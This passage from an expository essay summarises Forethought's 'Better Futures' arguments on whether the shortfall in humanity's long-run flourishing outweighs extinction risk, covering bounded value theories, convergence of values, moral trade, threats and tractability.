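where wᵢ is the wellbeing of person i and f is a function that always rises but never passes an upper limit. If a common-sense utopia is already near the limit, most decent futures are nearly as good as the best one, and the objection succeeds.

MacAskill and Assadi make three replies. The first is that a theory with a ceiling on value violates separability, the principle that what we should do now doesn't depend on how life went in distant places and times. Under such a theory, the value of creating another happy society depends on how many there have already been, so we would need to know about ancient societies and aliens to decide what to do today.

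Second, the ceiling may make no difference in practice. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations. Humanity would then affect only a tiny part of the total, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. The theory would therefore rank futures almost exactly as the total view does.

How well these replies work depends on the shape of the curve. The table measures total wellbeing, W, in units of one common-sense utopia and gives the value of adding ten utopias relative to adding one.

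| Formula for value | Nobody else in the universe | A million utopias elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| W/(W + 1) | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 1 − 2^(−W) | 2 times | 2 times |

The first formula behaves as the reply predicts. With a large background, ten utopias are ten times as good as one, and the ceiling no longer helps the objector. In the second formula, each utopia elsewhere halves the importance of all our options, so their ranking stays the same whatever aliens or ancient Egyptians did. This avoids both replies, but the formula has a serious drawback, because each added unit of misery counts for more than the last. If a solar system full of misery counts as minus one utopia, ten of them have a value of −1,023, while the best possible future has a value of 1. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of those ten would outweigh a 99.9 per cent chance of the best future.

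An objector might instead put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, ignoring everyone else in the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such theories can rank one option above another even when the second has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. These theories must also specify how good and bad things combine.

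If the ceiling applies to goods and bads separately, a tiny share of suffering can greatly reduce a future's value. Suppose one utopia takes us halfway to the ceiling on goods, and one solar system as bad as that utopia is good takes us halfway to an equal ceiling on bads. A civilisation that filled all 10^22 reachable star systems with happiness, except for one filled with misery, would then be worth only half the maximum.

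If the ceiling on value applies to goods minus bads, a million galaxies of joy and a million of equal misery cancel out, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding one happy solar system would then make the future mostly great. To avoid this jump, one reader proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed the simplest view of this type. He agreed that it avoids the jump, but said it still violates separability and probably makes near-term extinction look very good.

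This process of elimination leaves Moorhouse and MacAskill with only a narrow class of easygoing views, none of which they find very plausible. But they examine the problems with putting an upper limit on value more carefully than the problems with having no limit. The total view, which has no limit, implies that it is worth giving up a wonderful civilisation for a tiny chance of a vast one. Many people would find that harder to accept than the odd dependence on aliens that comes with a limit.

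Averaging the theories doesn't settle the matter either. Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal weight to a theory with no ceiling, on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.01 per cent of the best feasible future, and two theories with a ceiling, on which it is worth 80 per cent. The average is about 53 per cent, but this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three theories. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the discovery would have cut the weight of the theory with no ceiling by a factor of more than a billion, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call absurd. They prefer methods that give that theory more influence, but they draw no strong conclusion.

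A ceiling alone would not put extinction first, because survival does not guarantee a common-sense utopia. Suppose such a utopia is worth 80 per cent of the best feasible future, but only 30 per cent of surviving worlds reach one and the rest end up with futures worth 10 per cent. F is then 31 per cent, and with an 80 per cent chance of survival the shortfall is still about nine times as large a problem as non-survival. Most of that shortfall comes from the worlds that do not reach a common-sense utopia, which the objector would also find disappointing.

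### Could survival be worse than nothing?

MacAskill and Assadi's third reply is that badness seems to have no floor. In *Beyond Existential Risk* they imagine an "infernotopia", in which all the solar system's resources support beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose we could use a device that might painlessly end civilisation before this future begins, but would otherwise make the future ten times as large. If the original future is already close to a floor, the device is worth using even if it will almost certainly fail. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the device is worth using only if its chance of success exceeds 90 per cent. The second conclusion seems much more reasonable.

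A theory that limits how good the future can be, but not how bad, can imply that humanity's survival is bad in expectation. Suppose one happy solar system is close to the upper limit and badness grows in proportion to resources. Then the worst use of all 10^22 star systems is about 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good, and extinction would be preferable to survival if the chance of the worst future were greater than one in 10^22. This is awkward for an objector who wanted to show that extinction is the greater loss.

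Less extreme theories can also give survival a negative value, but only if the future contains much more suffering. MacAskill says that in unpublished work he gives bad things about four to ten times the weight of equally large good things. If all of a future's resources went to producing either good or bad things, that future would be worse than nothing only if more than 20 per cent of the resources produced bad things at the lower weight, or more than 9 per cent at the higher.

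In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one reader argued that survival could be bad, so improving the future is more reliably good than prolonging it. Another replied that reliably good ways of improving the future are hard to find, and that preventing extinction often looks like one of the safest choices. MacAskill agreed that survival could be bad, but doubted that wild animals would be the reason. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so he expects digital beings to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one. Whether survival is good would then depend mostly on how the digital beings' lives go.

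### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Another argument for a large shortfall concerns how efficiently a civilisation turns resources into value. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium might be a computer that produces pleasure with the least possible energy. Their "extremity of the best" hypothesis is that uses of resources that have positive value but fall clearly short of the best are, on average, less than a thousandth as efficient as near-best ones. If so, a happy civilisation that spanned the universe but made no valorium could be worth less than 0.1 per cent of the best feasible future.

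They reject the argument that a great future is unlikely because almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Civilisations do not choose arrangements at random, just as General Motors reliably makes cars even though almost no arrangement of matter is a car.

Moorhouse and MacAskill draw their supporting evidence from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought were worth ten years of life or more. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both writers were exaggerating. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but a factor of two is far less than a factor of a thousand.

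People perceive light, sound and weight roughly on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the physical stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. There is some evidence that pleasant feelings work the same way. This suggests that intensity has limits, although different kinds of experience could still differ enormously. For example, a second child born on the same day may add less joy than the first, even if holding a newborn is many times better than eating ice cream.

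MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Most people would probably choose the guarantee, or at least hesitate, which suggests they do not think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their own best moments. But we may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. Humans faced little evolutionary pressure to feel extreme joy, since nothing good that happens within an hour could help our genes as much as being killed would harm them. Other minds might be capable of pleasures as intense as our worst pains.

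MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, and they find this even harder to assess if wellbeing consists of satisfied desires or of goods such as knowledge and beauty. Moorhouse and MacAskill had been more confident of it, but their argument requires much less. If nearly every likely use is less than half as efficient as the best, a future made up of ordinary uses already fails to be mostly great. Such a future could still achieve 40 per cent of the best feasible value, though, which is a much smaller shortfall than if it achieved only 0.1 per cent.

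### Good futures that score almost nothing

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse himself warned of a "missing mood" in scoring futures against the best feasible one. A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best could be wildly better than the world today, with real joy, freedom and discovery, even though the fraction makes it sound barren. Our own world, even without its harm and pain, might score no higher.

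On the total view, a permanent common-sense utopia in one solar system falls well below the two-factor model's cut-off for survival. The model would therefore put this future, with its hundred billion happy people, in the same category as an empty planet. A reader of a risk tally based on the model could not tell which of the two outcomes a risk referred to unless the tally also described what life in each would be like.

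A low score also does not mean people should aim only for the very best futures. Another reader of the thread accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target, but preferred to steer society towards a very good, stable future that is easier to reach. The scale gives neither aim extra weight, because a gain from 10 to 20 per cent of the best feasible value counts as much as a gain from 90 to 100.

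## Would values converge on good ones without intervention?

One objection is that a civilisation that survives may not need anyone to improve its future in advance. It could use millions of years, enormous wealth and minds that reason far better than ours to work out what is worth wanting and correct its mistakes. If so, F is already high, survival is what matters, and a tally that ranks a shortfall beside extinction includes a problem that would be solved in time. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes a similar suggestion from Bostrom, that many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning that they would get closer and closer to the best course.

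If he is right, the ranking reverses. With an 80 per cent chance of survival and F at 90 per cent, ending the risk to survival would gain 18 points and ending the shortfall only 8. The ratio of the second gain to the first is about 0.44, down from 36 when F is 10 per cent.

### How likely would convergence have to be?

Suppose a surviving civilisation either converges on good values and achieves 90 per cent of the best feasible value, or fails to converge and achieves 5 per cent. The chance of survival is 80 per cent throughout the table.

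| Chance of convergence | F | Whole shortfall against whole risk (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10% | 36 |
| 20% | 22% | 14 |
| 50% | 48% | 4.4 |
| 88% | 80% | 1 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.44 |

The two problems are equal in size when F = S, so an optimist has to be at least 88 per cent confident of convergence to put survival first. If the chance of survival is 98 per cent, even certain convergence isn't enough, because the remaining 10 per cent shortfall would still be about five times as large a problem as the 2 per cent risk of extinction.

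*Beyond Existential Risk* reads Bostrom as saying that any civilisation good enough to achieve, for example, 1 per cent of possible value will go on to achieve 90 per cent. It compares this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. In this picture, a civilisation inside the "basin of attraction" moves towards the best future, and one outside it moves towards a future worth almost nothing.

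This picture makes mild drift harmless but severe drift as bad as extinction. Suppose the risk of extinction is 2 per cent, and the risk that drift will carry civilisation out of the basin permanently this century is 18 per cent. Survival in the two-factor model is then 80 per cent. If F is 90 per cent, preventing extinction gains 1.8 points and preventing the drift gains 16.2. So someone who accepts this picture still has to ask how likely civilisation is to leave the basin.

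A more extreme version holds that almost every surviving civilisation ends up with the same kind of society, either because people inevitably discover what is right or because cultural evolution pushes them all in the same direction. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator who holds all power. The society would depend mostly on what the dictator happened to want, and no competitor could force a change.

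### Does agreement so far point to convergence?

The most thorough treatment of the question is Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which examines whether convergence would be widespread, accurate and motivating. This would require most people with power to reach the right view of what makes the future good and care enough to act on it. They would also have to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who would keep helping the poor after learning that something else was better does not have this motive.

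People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their moral disputes are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Forethought replies that health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so agreement about them is weak evidence of shared ultimate values. Theories of wellbeing that all support curing diseases, for example, would conflict once people could design minds.

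Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president received a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and differences in values that look small now may grow as they reflect more. Future people may take moral reflection much further than today's philosophers have, and may redesign their own minds along the way.

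Almost no one now defends slavery, women have gained rights, and even dictatorships claim to be democracies. This record of moral progress looks like better evidence that values converge on good ones, but we judge the past by values that the same history gave us, so it is no surprise that history seems to have moved in the right direction. Forethought offers several explanations of the trend that give no reason to expect it to continue. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars, because such values suit an industrial economy, or because trade rewards conformity. If human labour lost its economic value, the economy would no longer favour liberal values in the same way.

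Progress is also easier to see than regress. On the total view, the fall in family size may have been a great loss, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility had never dropped below four children per woman. Many past reforms also happened because the victims organised and protested. Chickens can't do that, nor can people who will never exist or digital workers designed never to complain.

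Past agreement is therefore weak support for the 88 per cent confidence the optimist needs, though this doesn't show that reflection would fail. The case for convergence must rest instead on how future agents would reason and what they would want.

### Would people act on moral truth?

If moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, good arguments might eventually persuade everyone who reflects for long enough. A surprising number of commenters on drafts of the Forethought essay believed that even a global dictator would probably discover the right values and act on them.

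Forethought agrees that convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but doubts that people would be motivated to act on the correct view. That view might strike most people as strange, and following it might mean giving up much of what they like. According to externalism about moral judgement, a person can sincerely believe that something is right without being motivated to do it. For example, many people think they ought to give more to charity but don't.

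On the rival account, internalism, believing that something is right always brings some motivation to do it. This seems to help the optimist more, but it gives people a reason to avoid the belief. A ruler who expects a moral argument to change his mind can refuse to hear it. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that rulers could irrevocably commit their resources to their original purpose before anyone changes their minds. With AI that could enforce a constitution forever, one such decision might be permanent.

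But it is harder to avoid an argument forever than for an evening, and most people who dislike lectures about charity don't build institutions to prevent them. Even if the reply is right, then, convergence is still quite possible in a free society with plenty of time. The reply is much stronger against the claim that a dictatorship would correct itself, because only the dictator has to stop listening.

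### Would reflection lead everyone to the same place?

Someone who rejects moral realism can say that the good is whatever a person would want after ideal reflection, with all the facts and no mistakes in reasoning. This view narrows the gap between what morality requires and what people want, but it also makes different people less likely to want the same things.

Forethought imagines two people who reflect until they both accept classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet. They may also differ over how to reflect, such as how much weight to give simple theories against strong intuitions, or how far from their present values they are willing to go.

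Suppose that a near-best future depends on ten such questions and that two people have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. Their chance of agreeing on all ten is about 11 per cent. If the chance of agreement on each question is 99 per cent, it rises to about 90 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how much reflection increases agreement. It also matters how much value is lost when people disagree. If many different futures are mostly great, two people can answer half the questions differently and each still think the other's future is a good one.

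One possible basis for convergence is that all creatures avoid pain and seek pleasure, so everyone might converge on the states that attract minds most strongly. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people already value experiences that others find unpleasant, such as hard exercise and sad films. Some readers of their drafts expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get whatever those people wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be a best friend forever.

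Superintelligent AI advisers would remove many factual and logical errors, and each person might be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. But people would still choose their advisers and set the limits of their reflection. Politicians already pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. People may also ignore the results. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that endless ethical reflection would tell them to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway.

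Shared moral uncertainty could also lead to convergence. Agreement theorems in game theory and economics show that rational people who start with the same probabilities and know each other's current estimates cannot go on disagreeing. If many agents want to do what is right, whatever that is, they might pool their evidence, end up with similar probabilities for each moral theory, and make similar plans.

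The case for convergence depends mostly on the assumption that the agents start with the same probabilities. Suppose one person gives a theory an 80 per cent chance of being true and another gives it 20 per cent. Both then learn of an argument that they consider four times as likely to exist if the theory is true. The first person moves to 94 per cent and the second to 50. More arguments of the same strength would bring them together, but only if they agree about how strong each one is, and philosophers often disagree about that. Pooling evidence also doesn't bring agents with fixed causes to agreement. Someone devoted to helping chickens and someone devoted to helping cows can know all the same facts and still want different things. Even full agreement raises F only if the agents agree on something good.

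### What would very rich agents want?

Wealth might bring out good motives that are weak today. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first, but saving a second child does as much good as saving the first. As people get richer, they would therefore probably spend a growing share of their money on moral aims.

Economists can represent this with a quasilinear utility function, in which one good has diminishing returns and another does not. Suppose that an agent's utility is

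U = ln(x) + 0.001y,

where x is spending on the agent's own needs and y is spending on moral aims. An extra unit spent on x adds 1/x, and an extra unit spent on y always adds 0.001. The two are equal when x is 1,000, so the agent spends the first 1,000 units on itself and everything after that on moral aims.

| Budget | Spent on own needs | Spent on moral aims | Moral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
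| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |

If the moral motive were a thousand times weaker, the agent would keep all of a budget of a million but give away 99.9 per cent of a budget of a billion. So in a very rich civilisation, most resources could end up going towards doing good even if people had only a faint wish to do good. The only exceptions would be people with no such wish.

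The argument fails if the agent also has unlimited selfish wants. Forethought mentions people who might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or more copies of themselves, or more galaxies to own as collector's items. If we add a term 0.0011z to the function, where z is spending on copies of oneself, the agent spends 909 units on its ordinary needs, 999,091 on copies, and nothing on moral aims. All spending beyond ordinary needs goes to the strongest unlimited want, even if it is stronger by only a tenth.

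Some wants are limited for each person but not for everybody together. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a person who wants only to be the richest alive will stop caring about extra money once far enough ahead. But if many people want this, each will keep wanting more money to get ahead of the others.

Moral spending can also go to the wrong aims, such as endless temples to a favoured god. If everyone spent 99.9 per cent of their wealth on moral aims, but only a tenth of that spending went to worthwhile ones, about 10 per cent of all resources would be well used. F could therefore be low even in a very generous civilisation.

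Present-day evidence on the generosity of the rich is limited. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. But most billionaires reinvest most of what they earn, and MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that giving makes up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. The share of income seems to count against the argument and the share of spending for it. Some of the reinvested money may also go to charity later.

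Patience could also favour altruists. People who care about distant generations save more, so their share of wealth grows. If patient altruists start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and it grows by 3 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent, they will own half of it after about 470 years. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents lose out by the same arithmetic, because they grow more slowly than their competitors. The altruists' growth may be too slow, however, if people divide up space and settle lasting institutions first. Patient people also need not have good values, since a dynasty that saves for its own glory will grow just as fast.

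### Could a minority be enough?

Forethought considers full convergence unlikely and puts more hope in partial convergence with trade, in which only some people reach the right view, want to act on it, and bargain with everyone else. These people could be perhaps as few as one in a million, or about 8,000 today.

A rich collector who cares far more than anyone else about Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth. Moral trade, a term from a 2015 paper by Ord, works similarly. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie giving up littering, and both will think the world has improved. People who want a common-sense utopia could likewise keep the Milky Way while total utilitarians took the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get almost everything it wanted.

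Groups can also share the same resources. Suppose one group values only bliss, another only wisdom, and each controls half of everything. Working separately, each achieves half of what it could with all the resources. If they pool their resources to create beings who are both blissful and wise, each might achieve 90 per cent. Superintelligent negotiators might find many such bargains, and unbreakable contracts would remove the need for trust.

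Trade works badly between groups that each want as much as possible of one very specific thing. Two religions that agree on the importance of worship but not on the god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The initial share held by the group with good values then matters a great deal. Forethought guesses that if 1% of people are altruistic, about 10% of those with unlimited wants will be. Without trade, these altruists would get about a tenth of the contested resources, and they would still have to agree among themselves.

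The timing and rules of the bargain matter too. People today might willingly give up distant galaxies in exchange for health and comfort. Once they had as much comfort as they wanted, they might want the galaxies as well, and the altruists would have to offer far more. Majority voting could let most people ban something a minority valued enormously.

Concentrated power makes it less likely that any decision-maker holds the right view. If one person in a thousand holds it, a randomly chosen ruling group of ten has a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 almost certainly would. Rulers are not chosen at random, and the ambition that brings people to power may lower the chance further.

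### How threats could destroy the gains

Bargaining also allows extortion. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat, and if he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well. Either way, Bob may think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources this way even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

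Threats that people carry out can greatly reduce the future's value if bads weigh more than goods. Suppose 1 per cent of resources go to the worst possible uses and 99 per cent to the best. If bads and goods weigh the same, the future is worth 98 per cent of the maximum. If bads weigh ten times as much, the upper end of MacAskill's own estimate, it is worth 89 per cent, and if they weigh a hundred times as much, its value is negative.

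The table gives Forethought's judgement of whether trade would lead to a mostly great future, depending on which moral view is correct.

| Correct moral view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on goods minus bads, with bads not weighing much more | Likely | Likely |
| Ceiling on goods minus bads, with bads weighing much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Separate totals for goods and bads, with a ceiling on goods | Unlikely | Likely |
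| No ceiling, with bads not weighing much more | Unlikely, unless its aims fit well with other people's | The same |
| No ceiling, with bads weighing much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Preventing threats therefore matters on most of these views. Existing laws against blackmail and duress offer only partial guidance, since they leave many harmful threats legal, and it may be hard to draw a line that every group would accept. Little research on the subject has been published, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. Forethought admits that it has not studied the problem deeply.

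In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put F below 1 per cent. He raised his estimate to about 10 per cent after first encountering some of the arguments for convergence and trade, then revised it to between 5 and 10 per cent after studying them further. The 10 per cent in the standard example therefore already allows for some convergence, and an optimist who wants to raise it needs a reason to expect more convergence than MacAskill did.

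### What if different groups keep different shares?

Values might also converge on good ones in some places and not in others. If groups with different values settle different star systems, each will use its share in its own way. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the future could then have any value between almost nothing and the maximum, depending on how much space each group controls. Even if good values have a basin of attraction, some groups may start outside it. Giving people with better values a slightly larger share would make the whole future slightly better, without preventing any catastrophe.

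Dividing the future among a very large number of groups makes a mediocre outcome more certain. Suppose each group has a 10 per cent chance of using its resources perfectly and otherwise wastes them. With a single group, the future is worth either 0 or 100. With 10,000 independent groups of equal size, it will almost certainly be worth between 9 and 11. F is 10 per cent in both cases, so the shortfall is just as large. The greater certainty doesn't mean that the quality of the future is fixed and only survival remains to be decided. Whether anyone could raise the 10 per cent is a question of tractability.

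### Can reflection hold out against selection?

All these routes depend on people choosing their future, but Forethought lists a case in which they don't. Evolutionary pressures might determine the outcome even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view, because anyone who acted on it alone would be at a competitive disadvantage. Ideas also compete, and some may spread because they are hard to question rather than because they are true.

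*Beyond Existential Risk* is fairly optimistic that later generations will be able to agree to restrain these pressures, because they will probably understand them much better than we do. Agreement is most plausible when competition hurts everyone involved. For example, two powers racing to settle space may each burn resources they would rather keep, and both gain from a treaty if each can verify what the other is doing.

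Agreement is much harder with rivals who want growth for its own sake. Some settlers might burn most of each galaxy they reach so that they can travel 1 per cent faster to the next. Settlers who want to use galaxies for something worthwhile won't do this, so if the two groups set off together, the wasteful settlers will reach every distant galaxy first. They would gain nothing from a treaty, because they want expansion itself. Less extreme rivals could also have an advantage because they lack the qualities that convergence depends on. An agent that skips moral reflection saves time, one that ignores the suffering it causes has more methods available, and one that doesn't care what its successors value needn't use resources to prevent drift.

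The obvious remedy is to stop such agents from arising or growing powerful. That might require limits on reproduction, weapons and space settlement, and somebody with enough power to enforce them everywhere. The enforcer could then impose its own mistaken values or end the experimentation and disagreement that reflection needs. So trying to protect convergence from selection could lock in bad values, which convergence was supposed to prevent.

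How much restraint is necessary depends partly on physics. If settled star systems are easy to defend, a ruthless group gets only what it reaches first, and reflective groups can keep the rest indefinitely. If attack is easier than defence, or if a small advantage in speed decides who gets most of space, a single group that escapes the rules could ruin the outcome. Competition might also be less destructive than Bostrom fears. Any successful competitor has to be intelligent and keep learning, and if consciousness comes with being an intelligent agent that models itself, a highly competitive future would at least contain conscious beings. But their presence alone would fall far short of making the future near-best, and it would not bring F anywhere near 80 per cent.

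### Should worlds without convergence count for less?

Forethought rejects the idea that, if nobody else will come to share your values, the best way to improve the future by your own lights may be to seize as much power as you can. It compares how much a person could achieve in different cases. Suppose that nobody converges, that you have a billionth of the world's power, and that you could increase it a hundredfold. The future might then go from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything, a gain of about one part in a million. If a good share of humans, aliens and AIs would converge, the future is already worth far more. With S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, raising S by one part in 100,000 would gain as much, and Forethought thinks a person who devoted their life to the problem could do better than that.

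It also doubts the popular intermediate view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Shared human preferences are too vague to single out a narrow set of values, so if humans do converge, the cause is probably something that would also lead other minds to the same values, such as much better arguments for the correct view.

MacAskill also has a more personal reason for focusing on the worlds with broad convergence. He expects he would care much less about how the cosmos is used if there were no convergence at all. An optimist could use this to argue for putting survival first. Suppose convergence, with an F of 90 per cent, and no convergence, with an F of 2 per cent, are equally likely, and S is 80 per cent in both. If both worlds matter equally, the shortfall is about 4.7 times as large a problem as the risk to survival. If the world without convergence matters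 only a tenth as much, the ratio drops to about 0.9, making the risk to survival the slightly larger problem.

However, convergence can fail even if there is a moral truth and a great deal is at stake, because people may not find the truth or may not care about it. Adding a third, equally likely world of this kind, with an F of 2 per cent and full importance, raises the ratio again to about 5. Anyone who puts survival first on these grounds has to believe both that little is at stake if there is no moral truth and that people would nearly always follow the truth if there is one.

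## Can long-run values be steered as effectively as extinction risk can be reduced?

A problem can be enormous and still not be worth working on. The universe will eventually run down and end every civilisation in it, but nobody funds work on this because nobody knows of anything that would help. MacAskill and Trammell set out the SF model in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the *Better Futures* essays, and they concede there that the flourishing shortfall may be a problem of this kind. They think that if their case for working on it fails, it probably fails on tractability.

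This objection affects priorities but not a ranking by size. In the standard example, the shortfall is 36 times as large a problem as the risk to survival, whether or not anyone can reduce the shortfall. But a small problem that people can reduce may deserve the next hour or pound before a large one they can't.

### Why steering might be harder

People don't want to die, which makes it easier to gain support for preventing extinction. The US government values reducing risk at about $10 million for each expected life saved. On that basis, MacAskill and Trammell calculate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. They don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they think warnings about engineered diseases or AI will turn some of this hidden demand into action.

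The figure is shaky, because officials use it to judge rules that protect people from small, separate risks, and it may not apply to the death of a country's whole population. The contrast still holds, since hardly anyone would pay much to ensure that people eventually put distant star systems to good use. Some people would even resist improvements. If AI systems deserved welfare rights, for example, those who profit from them might oppose granting any.

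A single organisation can also supply technical remedies for many threats to survival. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or subsidise lamps that kill germs in the air, and a company can invest in alignment research. But changing the rules on AI rights, the ownership of space or collective decisions requires a government, and often several.

Timing is another difficulty. Questions such as who owns other star systems will probably arise late in an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Far more AI labour will be available by then, and work done today may prove irrelevant or have unintended effects. MacAskill and Trammell heavily discount the value of present work for this reason, but think it can still be very high after a 90 per cent cut. New fields also take years to build, as AI safety did, and superintelligence might arrive before a field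 devoted to flourishing achieves anything. They think work on the most neglected parts of that field looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

### Why it might be easier than it looks

MacAskill and Trammell argue that tractability varies less between problems than size or neglectedness does. They assume logarithmic returns, so each doubling of effort solves the same fraction of a problem. Suppose that fraction is usually 10 per cent. For a problem ten times less tractable, it is 1 per cent, so solving a tenth of the problem takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present resources. If a problem were ten times more tractable than usual, one doubling would solve it completely, and few large, neglected problems are that easy. Problems that seem tractable at all therefore often differ in tractability by no more than about a hundredfold.

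This argument limits the tractability penalty for work on flourishing, but a large penalty would still matter. If work on survival solves 10 per cent of the problem with each doubling of resources, and work on flourishing is 100 times less tractable, each doubling solves only 0.1 per cent of the flourishing shortfall. Solving a tenth of the shortfall would then take 100 doublings, more than any civilisation could manage. The first doubling might still be worthwhile, because the shortfall is so large and few people work on it.

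Ignorance about a new field is a reason to invest a little in it. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that flourishing is 1,000 times less tractable than survival and a 10 per cent chance that it is only ten times less. The expected return on flourishing work is then about 92 times lower than on survival work, not 1,000, and some early research could show which case is true. Work on flourishing also covers many areas. If ten of them each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being tractable, the chance that at least one was would be 89 per cent. But several depend on international agreement, so they may well fail together.

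MacAskill and Trammell are most persuaded by the record of AI safety and biosecurity. A decade earlier, someone worried about an AI takeover had almost nowhere to work or donate apart from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two admit they were very sceptical themselves. Research then clarified which approaches were promising, machine learning advanced, and there are now dozens of organisations where people can work or donate.

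This record shows that people in a field can learn to use money, but not how much risk the field has removed. It is also a selective sample, because people forget the speculative fields that never grew. Both examples also concern threats that could kill the people whose support the fields needed, an advantage that work on flourishing lacks.

### Multiplying the three factors

Logarithmic returns give a simple formula for the value of a small extra sum m:

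gain ≈ V × t × m / (B × ln 2),

where V is the value of solving the whole problem, t is the fraction that a doubling of effort solves, and B is what people already spend. Comparing two problems therefore means multiplying three ratios, for size, tractability and neglectedness.

MacAskill and Trammell estimate that the shortfall in flourishing is about 100 times larger than the risk to survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Work on flourishing would then do between 10 times (100 × 10 ÷ 100) and 1,000 times (100 × 100 ÷ 10) as much good as work on survival. They say neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, leaving a factor of about 100. Claiming only comparable priority is sensible, since they call the neglectedness figure a rough guess and tractability the least certain of the three.

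The table gives the tractability penalty that would make the two kinds of work equally valuable. The first two rows come from earlier examples, one with F at 50 per cent and one averaging an optimistic and a pessimistic case.

| Size of shortfall against risk to survival | Equally neglected | Shortfall 10 times more neglected | Shortfall 100 times more neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 400 |
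| 7.5 | 7.5 | 75 | 750 |
| 36 | 36 | 360 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

On the standard figures, with tenfold neglectedness, steering would have to be 360 times less tractable before survival took priority, which is well outside MacAskill and Trammell's range. But for someone who thinks the ratio of sizes is 7.5, steering would have to be only 75 times less tractable, which is within that range. The case for steering is therefore much more fragile for people who give some weight to a good default future.

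Neglectedness also matters less in the long run than these figures suggest. If returns are logarithmic, a fixed budget is best divided in proportion to V × t, regardless of current spending. With the standard sizes, the ideal share for flourishing is about 78 per cent with a tractability penalty of 10, 26 per cent with a penalty of 100, and 9 per cent with a penalty of 360. Flourishing therefore still receives some of the budget when the penalty is large, which fits MacAskill and Trammell's advice to support both kinds of work and base most career choices on personal fit.

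### Does low demand count twice?

Weak public interest in flourishing makes work on it more valuable because the problem is neglected, but also less valuable because people are hard to persuade. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that their main argument for considering the problem neglected may also be an argument against its tractability.

Neglect can count both for and against a project if it has both effects, but the effects differ between projects. Neglected problems get extra priority because the first few people to work on them can take the easiest opportunities. A small research group can do this without public support. But the indifference that kept others from working on a problem will also stop governments from signing a treaty on it.

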